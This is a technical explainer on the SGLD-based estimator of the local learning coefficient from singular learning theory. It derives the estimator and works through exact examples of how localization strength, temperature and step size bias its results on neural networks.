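# Running SGLD-based estimators of the local learning coefficient as a black box: settings, diagnostics and failures

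## What is the local learning coefficient, and how does the estimator compute it?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the shape of a neural network's loss around a particular setting of its weights. Roughly, it measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights with almost as low a loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. A neural network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it has learned, so researchers use the LLC to measure a trained network's complexity. They also track it during training, where changes in it often accompany changes in what the network can do.

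Exact values of the local learning coefficient are known for only a few families of models. For other models, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed an estimator that starts at the trained weights, perturbs them with a noisy sampler, and measures how much the loss rises. The code is a short loop around an ordinary training step, and most problems with the estimator arise where the code departs from the theory behind it.

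### Counting the good weights nearby

Let $L_n(w)$ be the average loss of a network with weights $w$ on a dataset of $n$ examples. The theory requires this loss to be a negative log-likelihood, which covers cross-entropy and squared error. Let $L(w)$ be the population loss, which is the expected loss over the distribution the data come from. A point $w^*$ is a local minimum of $L$ if no point in some small ball around it has lower population loss.

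For a tolerance $t$, let $V(t)$ be the volume of the set of weights in that ball whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $t$. The LLC measures how quickly $V(t)$ shrinks as $t$ approaches zero.

For the quadratic bowl $L(w) = w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the weights whose loss is within $t$ of the minimum fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{t}$, so their volume $V(t)$ is proportional to $t^{d/2}$. A steeper bowl has a smaller constant of proportionality but the same exponent.

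The other standard example is $L(w_1, w_2) = w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is zero along both axes. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below $t$ is $8t^{1/4} - 4t^{1/2}$. For small $t$ the first term dominates, so the exponent is 1/4. At $t = 10^{-4}$ the area is 0.76, compared with 0.0003 for the two-dimensional bowl. Reducing $t$ by another factor of ten thousand shrinks the bowl's area by the same factor, but shrinks the area in this example by a factor of only about ten.

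Watanabe found the general law, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

$$V(t) \approx c\, t^{\lambda} (-\log t)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } t \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The multiplicity $m$, an integer, is 1 in both examples, so the logarithm drops out. A minimum is degenerate if the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, or not at all, in some directions. The LLC is always $d/2$ at a non-degenerate minimum and smaller at a degenerate one. A lower LLC therefore means a more degenerate minimum, with a larger volume of low-loss parameters around it.

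The exponent depends on how the flat directions combine. In $w_1^2 w_2^4$ the weights multiply, so either one can hold the loss near zero on its own, and the exponent is the smaller of the two one-dimensional exponents, 1/2 and 1/4. If the loss were the sum $w_1^2 + w_2^4$, both weights would have to be small at once, and the exponents would add to 3/4. For the product, the matrix of second derivatives at the origin doesn't help find the exponent, because every entry is zero. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the usual curvature formula for the volume divides by the square root of that matrix's determinant, so it fails at the minima that neural networks have.

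Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved. They prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables does not affect $\lambda$, because it scales volumes by a bounded factor and leaves the exponent the same.

The LLC measures a solution's complexity relative to a given model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that blends two functions, $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is a trivial function such as the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The LLC is $\lambda = 1/2$ at $w = 1$, where the model computes the trivial function, and $\lambda = 1/16$ at $w = 0$, where it computes the lookup table. The lookup table therefore counts as the simpler solution, because a much wider range of $w$ approximates it well in this artificial model.

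### From volume to a formula

Nobody can measure a volume in a million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues go through a quantity from Bayesian statistics, the free energy, which contains $\lambda$ as a coefficient. Integrate over a small ball $B$ around $w^*$, with $\varphi$ a prior over weights:

$$F_n = -\log \int_{B} e^{-n L_n(w)}\, \varphi(w)\, dw .$$

Relative to its value at $w^*$, the integrand is close to 1 where the loss exceeds $L_n(w^*)$ by much less than $1/n$, and close to 0 where it exceeds it by much more. The integral therefore behaves like $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives

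$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n ,$$

with leftover terms that grow no faster than $\log \log n$. Solve for $\lambda$ and there is an estimator, $(F_n - nL_n(w^*))/\log n$, that nobody can run. It needs an intractable integral, and it needs a sampler that stays inside a ball with a hard wall.

The wall goes first. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian centred at $w^*$, which penalises distance smoothly. Weights near $w^*$ then follow the distribution

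$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

This distribution is the local posterior. The localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly the Gaussian concentrates the distribution around $w^*$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ scales the loss, so at low $\beta$ the distribution spreads out to higher losses.

The estimator uses $F(1)$, where $F(\beta)$ is the free energy with the loss multiplied by $\beta$. The derivative of $F$ at $\beta$ is the average of $nL_n(w)$ under the posterior at inverse temperature $\beta$, and $F(0) = 0$ if the prior integrates to 1. So $F(1)$ is the mean of these averages over all $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Because the average falls as $\beta$ rises, it equals $F(1)$ at exactly one $\beta$ in that range. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) proves that this $\beta$, multiplied by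 $\log n$, tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The estimator therefore samples only at $\beta = 1/\log n$ instead of integrating over $\beta$.

Putting the average of $nL_n(w)$ in place of $F_n$ gives the LLC estimate:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The estimator samples weights from the local posterior, measures how far their average loss lies above the loss at the starting weights, and multiplies that difference by $n\beta$. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an estimate of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of only 0.0014. Later work such as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) keeps this formula but treats $\beta$, like $\gamma$, as a setting to choose, and both choices affect the estimate.

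### Why it works on one parameter

Without the Gaussian pull, $\lambda$ can be computed by hand for the loss $w^{2k}$, which has its minimum at 0. The loss is at most $t$ on the interval from $-t^{1/(2k)}$ to $t^{1/(2k)}$. The length of this interval is proportional to $t^{1/(2k)}$, so $\lambda = 1/(2k)$, which is $1/2$ for a parabola and $1/4$ for $w^4$.

Now the estimator's side. Write $s = n\beta$. The local posterior is proportional to $e^{-s w^{2k}}$, and its normalising constant is

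$$Z(s) = \int e^{-s w^{2k}} dw = C\, s^{-1/(2k)},$$

where the substitution $u = s^{1/(2k)} w$ pulls out all the dependence on $s$. The expected loss is minus the derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $s$, which is $1/(2ks)$. Multiply by $s$ and the answer is $1/(2k)$, at every temperature. For $w^4$ with $n\beta = 100$ the average loss is 0.0025; with $n\beta = 1000$ it is 0.00025; both products are 1/4. Colder sampling stays closer to the minimum and meets lower losses, and the factor $n\beta$ compensates exactly.

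The same result holds whenever $V(t)$ is a pure power $c\,t^\lambda$. Then $n\beta$ times the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with shape $\lambda$, whose mean is $\Gamma(\lambda+1)/\Gamma(\lambda) = \lambda$. This ratio is the central step in Watanabe's proof. The variance is also $\lambda$, so for an LLC of 100 a single draw is typically within about 10 of the right answer, and averaging over draws reduces the error further.

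Real estimates depend on the temperature because the volume of parameters within a given loss tolerance follows a pure power law only in the limit of small tolerances, and because a Gaussian pull of any strength adds a term that the calculation leaves out.

### Drawing the weights

Everything now rests on sampling from the local posterior. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, designed for datasets too large to process at every step. Each step changes the weights by

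$$\Delta w = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(-\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\right) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \varepsilon),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $m$ is the batch size and $\varepsilon$ the step size. The bracket contains a gradient step downhill in loss and a tug back toward $w^*$. Without $\eta$ this would be ordinary training with a restoring force. The noise keeps the weights from settling, and its variance is tied to the step size so that the two forces balance at the right spread.

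For a quadratic loss, where the target is a Gaussian with variance $1/a$, the update with exact gradients settles at variance $1/(a(1 - \varepsilon a/4))$. This approaches the correct value as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero but is slightly too large for any finite step size. SGLD skips the accept-or-reject test on the full dataset that classical samplers use to correct this error.

Estimating each gradient from a small batch of examples adds a second source of randomness. Welling and Teh argue that this batch noise matters less as the step size $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because its variance is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ while the variance of the injected noise is $\varepsilon$. Their convergence argument requires step sizes that decrease to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. They also suggested, as a practical alternative, holding the step size constant once it is small enough.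 The LLC estimator uses a constant step size throughout.

Lau and colleagues save one more computation. The loss on the current batch is an unbiased estimate of $L_n(w)$, and the gradient calculation produces it anyway, so they record that number and never evaluate the full dataset at the sampled weights. The procedure is then:

1. Set $\beta = 1/\log n$, or choose $n\beta$ some other way, and choose $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$, the batch size $m$ and the number of steps $T$.
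2. Copy the trained weights $w^*$ into $w$.
3. Take a batch of $m$ examples, compute its loss at $w$, and record it.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss, add the pull toward $w^*$ and fresh Gaussian noise as in the update above, and move $w$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $T$ steps are done.
6. Discard the early part of the record, the burn-in, when the weights were still spreading out from $w^*$. Average what remains.
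7. Subtract the loss at $w^*$ on the full dataset, and multiply by $n\beta$.

One pass through steps 3 to 5 is a chain, and each recorded step is a draw. People usually run several chains and average the results.

Recent papers often replace plain SGLD with a preconditioned sampler, which sets each parameter's step size according to the size of its past gradients. The estimator's formula stays the same. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses such a sampler for transformers, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses one for reinforcement learning agents, with regret in place of the loss.

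### What Watanabe proved, and what the code replaces

Watanabe's main theorem concerns the average of $nL_n(w)$ under an exact posterior at $\beta = 1/\log n$. Subtract the loss at the population minimum $w_0$, divide by $\log n$, and his expansion becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \lambda + U_n\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2\log n}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log n}\right),$$

where $U_n$ is a random variable with mean zero. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the local version: the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average over datasets approaches $\lambda$ as $n$ grows. The conditions include a bounded neighbourhood with no lower loss anywhere inside it and no equally good point that is more degenerate than $w_0$. They also include a technical condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. It holds automatically when some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and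 Lau and colleagues write that for real data it is unclear how reasonable it is. The routine in the seven steps above differs from this theorem in five places.

The theorem requires a bounded region, but a Gaussian has infinite tails. Lau and colleagues show that their estimator recovers the coefficient of the Gaussian-weighted free energy. The claim that this coefficient equals the LLC for suitable $\gamma$ is a conjecture, supported so far by their experiments.

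**Finite data.** The error terms shrink as $\log n$ grows, so adding data reduces them slowly. For an LLC of 100 and a million examples, the square-root factor is about 1.9, and halving it would take $10^{24}$ examples. In some models, including all non-degenerate ones, $U_n$ is zero and only the $1/\log n$ term remains. That term comes from a constant-order error in Watanabe's criterion, which Imai (2019) examined in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*. At a million examples, dividing by $\log n$ still leaves 7% of the constant.

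The theorem averages over the whole posterior, but an SGLD chain only approximates that average because it takes finitely many steps of finite size, with no accept-or-reject test. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no one has yet proved that such chains converge on losses like those of neural networks.

Watanabe's posterior uses the full dataset. Furman and Lau (2024) write in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that using batch gradients instead removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, leaving only evidence from tests.

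The theorem subtracts the loss at a minimum of the population loss, which is unknown in practice. The code instead subtracts the loss at the trained weights, using the same data to train the weights and compute the loss. In a non-degenerate model, this reuse improves the estimate.

In a regular model, the average of $nL_n(w)$ lies $d/(2\beta)$ above its training minimum, so subtracting that minimum and multiplying by $\beta$ gives almost exactly $d/2$. The training loss at the population minimum is about $d/(2n)$ higher, and using it as the baseline instead makes the estimate about 7% too low at a million examples. The gap between the two baselines is much larger in degenerate models, and Watanabe advises against substituting one for the other. Lau and colleagues tried both in deep linear networks, which multiply a series of matrices and have known learning coefficients, and saw no harm from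 using the trained weights. Training may also stop at a point that minimizes neither the training loss nor the population loss, and then no theorem justifies the subtraction.

### Black-box use

In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) announced devinterp, a Python library that wraps the procedure in one function, `estimate_learning_coeff`. They also warned that the method is "not a plug-and-play observable printing press" and told users to expect negative estimates, infinite estimates and tedious tuning.

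Black-box use means ignoring that warning. The user runs the routine on a trained network, with default settings or settings from someone else's paper, and takes the output as the network's LLC without checking any of the five replacements. The code does not prevent this. Its last step is a subtraction and a multiplication, which give a result for any list of losses, whether or not the weights that produced them came from the local posterior.

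## How do localization strength and temperature change the estimate?

The local posterior has two settings that the user must choose, the localization strength γ and the inverse temperature β, which enters as the product nβ. For simple losses, a short calculation gives their exact effect on the estimate. The calculation assumes a perfect sampler, so the errors below come only from the settings.

### Each direction has half a unit to share

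Suppose the loss near the starting weights is a quadratic bowl. Along each axis of the bowl, moving a distance $x$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction (an eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). The local posterior then splits into one independent factor per axis, proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (n\beta h + \gamma)\,x^2\right),$$

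so $x$ is Gaussian with variance $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$. The average rise in loss along the axis is $\tfrac12 h$ times this variance. Multiplying by $n\beta$ and adding up the axes gives

$$\hat\lambda = \sum_i \frac12 \cdot \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i + \gamma}.$$

With γ at zero, every curved direction contributes ½ and the sum is $d/2$, the correct value for a non-degenerate minimum. With γ above zero, the Gaussian pull takes a share. The average of $\tfrac12\gamma x^2$ is $\tfrac12\gamma/(n\beta h + \gamma)$, which together with the loss's contribution makes exactly ½. Each direction has half a unit to divide between the loss and the pull, in the ratio $n\beta h$ to $\gamma$, and the estimator records only the loss's share. The two shares are equal at $h = \gamma/(n\beta)$. Directions much flatter than that barely count. (Without the factor ½, this sum is what statisticians call the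 effective number of parameters in ridge regression.)

Lau and colleagues used up to a million examples in their deep linear networks, with β = 1/log n and γ = 1. At a million examples, nβ is about 72,400 and the break-even curvature is 0.000014, so a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.49999. Settings for transformers look very different. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the open language model Pythia-6.9B. The break-even curvature is then 30, and a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.016. A milder pair, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, gives 0.065.

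The table shows how much each of four kinds of direction contributes to the estimate. The second pair of settings is roughly what Lau and colleagues used on MNIST's 60,000 training images, if they kept β = 1/log n there.

| Loss along the direction | True contribution | nβ ≈ 72,400, γ = 1 | nβ ≈ 5,450, γ = 100 | nβ = 30, γ = 200 | nβ = 10, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, curvature 100 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.385 |
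| Quadratic, curvature 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| Quadratic, curvature 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.176 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| $w^4$ | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.161 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure the bias in any published network, which would require the network's curvatures in all directions. Chen and Murfet looked for Hessian spectra of large transformers and found none. The closest figure they had was a largest eigenvalue of 150, for a ResNet with 270,000 parameters. A direction that steep would contribute 0.417 at their Pythia settings, a modest underestimate. If most of the directions that matter have curvatures near 1, the same settings miss nearly all of their contribution.

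The bias can also reverse the ranking of two minima. Suppose one minimum has ten directions of curvature 100, another has forty directions of curvature 1, and all other directions are flat. The true coefficients are 5 and 20, but at nβ = 30 and γ = 200 the estimates are 4.7 and 2.6. This matters because people often fall back on rankings when they doubt the values. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their estimates for transformers but have reason to believe that the order is right. That may well be true of the attention heads they studied, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

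### Flatter directions need a weaker pull

In the quadratic case only the ratio γ/(nβ) matters, so doubling both settings changes nothing. Degenerate directions behave differently. For the loss $w^{2k}$ the local posterior is proportional to $\exp(-n\beta w^{2k} - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}w^2)$. Substituting $u = (n\beta)^{1/(2k)}w$ turns this into

$$\exp\!\left(-u^{2k} - \frac{\gamma}{2\,(n\beta)^{1/k}}\,u^2\right),$$

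and the estimate is the average of $u^{2k}$. Both settings now enter only through $\gamma/(n\beta)^{1/k}$, so the pull is harmless only if

$$\gamma \ll (n\beta)^{1/k}.$$

γ must be far below nβ for $w^2$, the square root of nβ for $w^4$, and the fourth root of nβ for $w^8$. These limits are 72,400, 269 and 16 at nβ = 72,400, and 30, 5.5 and 2.3 at nβ = 30.

For the loss $w^4$ with nβ = 30, γ = 200 is far too large, and the localization term almost entirely determines how far the weight can move. The weight's distribution is close to a Gaussian with variance 1/200, so the average of $w^4$ is about 3/200², or 0.000075. Multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of about 0.002, against a true value of 0.25. Lowering γ to 10 raises the estimate to 0.14, and lowering it to 1 gives 0.235.

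The same settings give 0.115 for $w^2$, where the truth is 0.5. Strong localization cuts the estimate by a factor of about four in the quadratic direction and more than a hundred in the quartic one. The distortion is largest in degenerate directions, which the LLC is meant to weight correctly.

Setting β = 1/log n removes the problem in the limit, because nβ then grows with the dataset and every ceiling eventually rises far above any fixed γ. For very flat directions, this requires a very large dataset. If γ = 10 and the loss is $w^8$, nβ must reach 100 million for the ceiling to be ten times γ, which takes about two billion examples. Lau and colleagues leave open the exact condition on γ under which their conjecture about the Gaussian pull holds. The inequality above is such a condition for a single parameter, but nobody has one for a whole network.

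A completely flat direction contributes zero to the true coefficient, and its estimated contribution is also zero at any localization strength or temperature. The pull toward w* is useful here because without it the local posterior would spread indefinitely along the flat direction and the sampler would leave the neighbourhood of w*.

### When the pull dominates everywhere

Now let the pull win in every direction, so that $n\beta h_i$ is much smaller than γ for all $i$. Each term of the sum becomes $n\beta h_i/(2\gamma)$, and the curvatures add up to the trace of the Hessian:

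$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

This is an ordinary measure of how sharp the minimum is, and it no longer depends on the exponent $\lambda$. A minimum with many gentle directions gets the same score as one with a few steep directions if their curvatures add up to the same total.

Lau and colleagues compare the LLC estimator with some of the flatness measures inspired by PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's error on new data. These measure how much the loss rises when Gaussian noise is added to the weights, which is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ for noise of variance σ². Apart from the factor nβ, the LLC estimator has the same form, but it uses the local posterior instead of the Gaussian. Lau and colleagues argue that this is the important difference, since in singular models the local posterior is "decidedly *not* Gaussian". Their argument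 holds when γ is small, but when γ is large the local posterior is nearly a Gaussian of variance 1/γ, so the estimate is about nβ times the PAC-Bayes quantity with σ² = 1/γ.

Flatness measures of this kind are known to depend on how a network's weights are scaled, even when its outputs stay the same. In a network with ReLU activations (which pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero), dividing one layer's weights by a positive constant and multiplying the next layer's by the same constant changes the trace of the Hessian but not the outputs. For example, consider a two-weight model with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, which is zero wherever $ab = 1$. At each of those points, the true LLC is ½ and the one nonzero curvature is $a^2 + b^2$. The curvature is 2 at $a = b = 1$ and about 100 at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$, although the model computes the same function at both points. With nβ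 = 30 and γ = 200, the LLC estimates at these two points are 0.12 and 0.47, respectively. With nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, both are 0.50.

Lau and colleagues tested this invariance by rescaling two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same up to statistical error. They had to set a preconditioner by hand, giving each layer its own step size, because rescaling makes the loss much steeper in some directions than others and plain SGLD would need impractically small steps. Invariance also requires weak localization, because the Gaussian term penalizes Euclidean distance, which depends on how the network is parameterized. They describe the test as a specific, easy case and do not claim to have checked the property in general.

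There is some evidence that LLC estimates on real transformers do not reduce to the Hessian's trace, though it comes from a small model. Wang and colleagues estimated an LLC for each attention head of a two-layer transformer, holding all other weights fixed. They report that the LLC consistently did better than the Hessian's trace, the Hessian's rank, and the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of sensitivity.

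### From 1/log n to a fixed nβ

Later work on transformers mostly dropped Watanabe's β = 1/log n and chose nβ directly. Lau and colleagues' transformer experiment had already partly departed from Watanabe's choice by setting β = 1/log(100), where 100 matches the training batch size rather than the number of training examples.

Chen and Murfet justify using other temperatures as a convenience, because the sampler behaves better at them. The SGLD update from the previous section shows why, since it multiplies the loss gradient by nβ. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the chain diverges once the step size exceeds $4/(n\beta h + \gamma)$. For a curvature of 150, that limit is about 0.0000004 at nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, and about 0.002 at the Pythia settings, which allow step sizes thousands of times larger. Batch gradient noise is another reason to lower nβ, because the variance it adds to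 each step grows with the square of nβ.

It is less clear whether the result still estimates the LLC. Chen and Murfet say it does, citing another theorem of Watanabe's, which allows β = β₀/log n for constants β₀ other than 1. But that theorem holds β₀ constant as n grows. If nβ is instead fixed at 10, β₀ keeps shrinking, from 0.00014 at a million examples to 0.0000002 at a billion, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

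What happens instead follows from the definition. As n grows with nβ fixed, the training loss approaches the population loss $L$, and the local posterior approaches a fixed distribution proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2)$. The estimate approaches

$$n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big)$$

under that distribution. More data makes the answer more precise, but the quantity it converges to depends on nβ and γ and generally differs from λ.

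There are still arguments for fixing nβ. Under the 1/log n rule, nβ depends on the amount of data, so two people who study the same network with different amounts of data measure different neighbourhoods of w*. A fixed nβ removes that difference. The random error in Watanabe's expansion is also proportional to the square root of β₀, so warmer sampling reduces it. Finally, the 1/log n rule is justified only in a limit that networks with millions of parameters may never reach.

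An nβ value copied from another paper may also be on the wrong scale, because nβ multiplies the loss and papers define the loss differently. Wang and colleagues average the loss over all next-token predictions in a sequence, while Chen and Murfet sum it. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the two losses differ by a factor of 1,023, so nβ = 30 on the averaged loss is equivalent to nβ ≈ 0.03 on the summed loss.

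### Temperature as a choice of resolution

Chen and Murfet propose treating temperature as a setting that controls how much detail the measurement picks up.

The one-parameter loss $L(w) = w^4 + 0.1\,w^2$ shows how nβ affects the estimate. Very close to zero the quadratic term dominates, so the true LLC is ½. The two terms are equal where the loss is 0.02, and above that level the loss looks like $w^4$, whose LLC is ¼. The typical rise in loss during sampling is about λ/(nβ), so nβ determines which part of the curve the sampler explores. With no localization term, the estimator gives 0.30 at nβ = 10, 0.33 at nβ = 30 and 0.499 at nβ = 72,400. The low-nβ results describe the coarse shape of the loss quite well, but they are wrong as estimates of the true LLC.

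For language models, Chen and Murfet break the distribution of text into patterns, which they call modes, and rank them by strength. One strong mode in their text data is the word "to" following phrases such as "in response" and "in order". Dropping the weak modes gives a simplified distribution. They prove that if replacing the real distribution with the simplified one changes the model's loss and gradients only slightly, the LLC estimates for the two distributions differ by at most a bound that grows with nβ. At low nβ, one can drop many modes without changing the estimate much. As nβ increases, rarer patterns, such as uncommon pairs of words, begin to add to the measured complexity.

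The same argument may explain why the estimator gives sensible results on language models, whose training rarely stops at the local minimum that the theory requires. Chen and Murfet suggest that the weights may be a minimum of the simplified loss, which is built from the patterns the model has learned, but they say they have not fully resolved the question.

Their theorem requires nβ times the largest curvature to be smaller than γ, so the localizing pull must be stronger than the pull of the loss in every direction. For a quadratic loss, each direction then contributes less than ¼ to the estimate, when its true contribution is ½. At the Pythia settings the condition allows curvatures up to 30, well below the 150 measured in the ResNet. Chen and Murfet note that halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, but that moves the estimator further toward the trace of the Hessian.

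The experimental evidence for the resolution view is suggestive but thin. *Interpreting Complexity*, a 2025 forum post, tracks the loss of each input separately during sampling in a small transformer trained on modular addition and modular multiplication. A map of these per-input values over the multiplication table shows no strong pattern at high temperature and spirals at lower temperatures. Inputs also cluster differently as the temperature changes. This is good evidence that temperature changes the measurement. The post's explanation is weaker, because it defines high temperature as allowing wider exploration but later claims that only low temperatures disturb the important circuits, which is the opposite of what the definition implies. Chen and Murfet themselves write that published work on transformers had hardly studied the effect of β beyond selecting settings.

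If temperature sets the resolution of an estimate, the estimate needs to be reported with its nβ and γ. Two estimates taken at different settings are then not comparable, and neither approximates λ in the sense of the volume law. Theorems about λ, including the free energy formula that motivates the method, do not automatically apply to these estimates.

### How strong should the pull be?

When chains misbehave, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and, instead of raising it, lowering the step size and lengthening the chain. They warn that a large γ can overwhelm the gradient and make the sampler insensitive to the local geometry. A larger γ does help against negative estimates, which have several causes and are discussed in a later section.

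The recommended range for γ comes mostly from deep linear networks, where nβ was between about 8,700 and 72,400. At those values, γ = 10 is harmless for quadratic directions and nearly harmless for $w^4$. At nβ = 30, the same γ reduces the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 from 0.5 to 0.375. The range therefore doesn't carry over to transformer work, where nβ is low. Lau and colleagues didn't always follow it themselves, and used γ = 100 for both their transformer and their MNIST network.

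γ also probably had little effect in the runs behind the advice. In a flat direction, the pull toward w* needs about 2/(εγ) steps to take effect. Lau and colleagues sampled their ResNets with ε = 0.0000002 and γ = 1, so the pull needed about ten million steps, but their chains had at most 3,000. Over such a chain, a weight in a flat direction drifts by about 0.02, while the target local posterior has a spread of 1. The sampler stayed near w* because the chain was short, and γ = 0 would have given almost the same result. The same is true of the deep linear networks, where the pull needed at least four million steps and the chains had 10,000 to 50,000. These experiments are good evidence that the estimator works when the pull is negligible, but they provide little evidence about how it behaves when the pull is active.

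With the Pythia settings of ε = 0.0001 and γ = 300, the localization pull takes effect in about 67 steps, so it is active within the 100-step chains.

At low nβ, no value of γ both keeps the sampler near the trained weights and gives a faithful count. At nβ = 30, recording 95% of the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 requires γ of about 1.6 or less. The local posterior then has a spread of at least 0.8 in every flat direction, often far more than the size of the weights, so a chain that ran long enough would leave the neighbourhood it was supposed to measure. At nβ = 72,400, γ can be as high as 3,800 for the same direction, which gives a spread of 0.016. High nβ therefore allows a γ strong enough to hold the sampler in place and weak enough not to distort the count, but it requires a much smaller step size and a longer chain.

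## What happens when the step size or the chain length is wrong?

With a perfect sampler, the estimate would depend only on γ and nβ. With SGLD, it also depends on the step size, the chain length and the batch size. Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting for accuracy. They warn that too small a step causes underestimates, and too large a step causes overestimates or makes the chain diverge. On a quadratic loss, both errors have exact formulas.

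### Steps that are too large

Take one axis of a quadratic bowl with curvature $h$, and write $a = n\beta h + \gamma$ for the combined strength of the loss and the pull toward w*. With exact gradients, the SGLD update for the distance $x$ from w* is

$$x_{t+1} = \left(1 - \tfrac{\varepsilon a}{2}\right)x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, \varepsilon).$$

Each step shrinks the old position by a fixed factor and adds fresh noise, so the variance follows $v_{t+1} = (1 - \varepsilon a/2)^2\, v_t + \varepsilon$. It stops changing when

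$$v = \frac{1}{a\,(1 - \varepsilon a/4)}.$$

The correct variance is $1/a$. An axis contributes to the LLC estimate in proportion to its variance, so SGLD inflates the contribution by a factor of $1/(1 - \varepsilon a/4)$. This factor is about 1.05 at $\varepsilon a = 0.2$, 1.33 at $\varepsilon a = 1$, 2 at $\varepsilon a = 2$ and 4 at $\varepsilon a = 3$. At $\varepsilon a = 4$ the multiplier $1 - \varepsilon a/2$ reaches −1, so each step moves the weight across the minimum to the same distance on the other side. Above 4 each jump is longer than the one before, and the loss grows until it overflows.

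All directions share one step size, so the steepest one limits how large that step can be. A single direction can make an otherwise accurate estimate wrong. For example, a direction with εa = 3.9 contributes 20 instead of ½.

Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200 for their two-layer transformer, which puts the stability limit at a curvature of about 127. They also report that the largest Hessian eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training. On an exact quadratic with that curvature, each step would multiply the displacement by −74. Their chains nevertheless gave smooth, interpretable curves. The eigenvalue was much smaller for most of training, and the Hessian calculation used only three data samples. Their estimates for single attention heads also hold all other weights fixed, which can lower the largest curvature but not raise it. Cross-entropy also usually grows more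 slowly than a quadratic far from the minimum, so a chain can bounce across a steep valley without diverging. It then returns a finite estimate that depends on the step size.

When the loss has an upper limit, a failing chain produces no overflow. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* samples with regret as the loss, meaning the shortfall from the best achievable return. It warns that a high step size, combined with weak localization and low nβ, makes the chain spend most of its time at the regret of a generic policy. The estimate is then roughly nβ times the gap between that regret and the trained agent's, and it can look ordinary.

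Degenerate directions have no fixed stability limit. For the loss $w^4$, ignoring the pull, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t\,(1 - 2\varepsilon n\beta\, x_t^2) + \eta_t .$$

Near the minimum any step size works, because the curvature vanishes there. Beyond a distance of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n\beta}$, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started. The noise will eventually carry any chain past that distance, so strictly speaking the sampler diverges at every step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland collect older theorems showing this divergence for losses whose gradient grows faster than linearly. They also prove that the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the theorems apply to every such network with more than one layer.

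A chain that will eventually diverge can take an extremely long time to do so. At ε = 2×10⁻⁸ and nβ ≈ 72,400, a chain on $w^4$ diverges once it is about 26 from the minimum, whereas the local posterior has a spread of about 0.035. At ε = 0.001 that distance falls to 0.12, and the noise would soon carry a chain past it.

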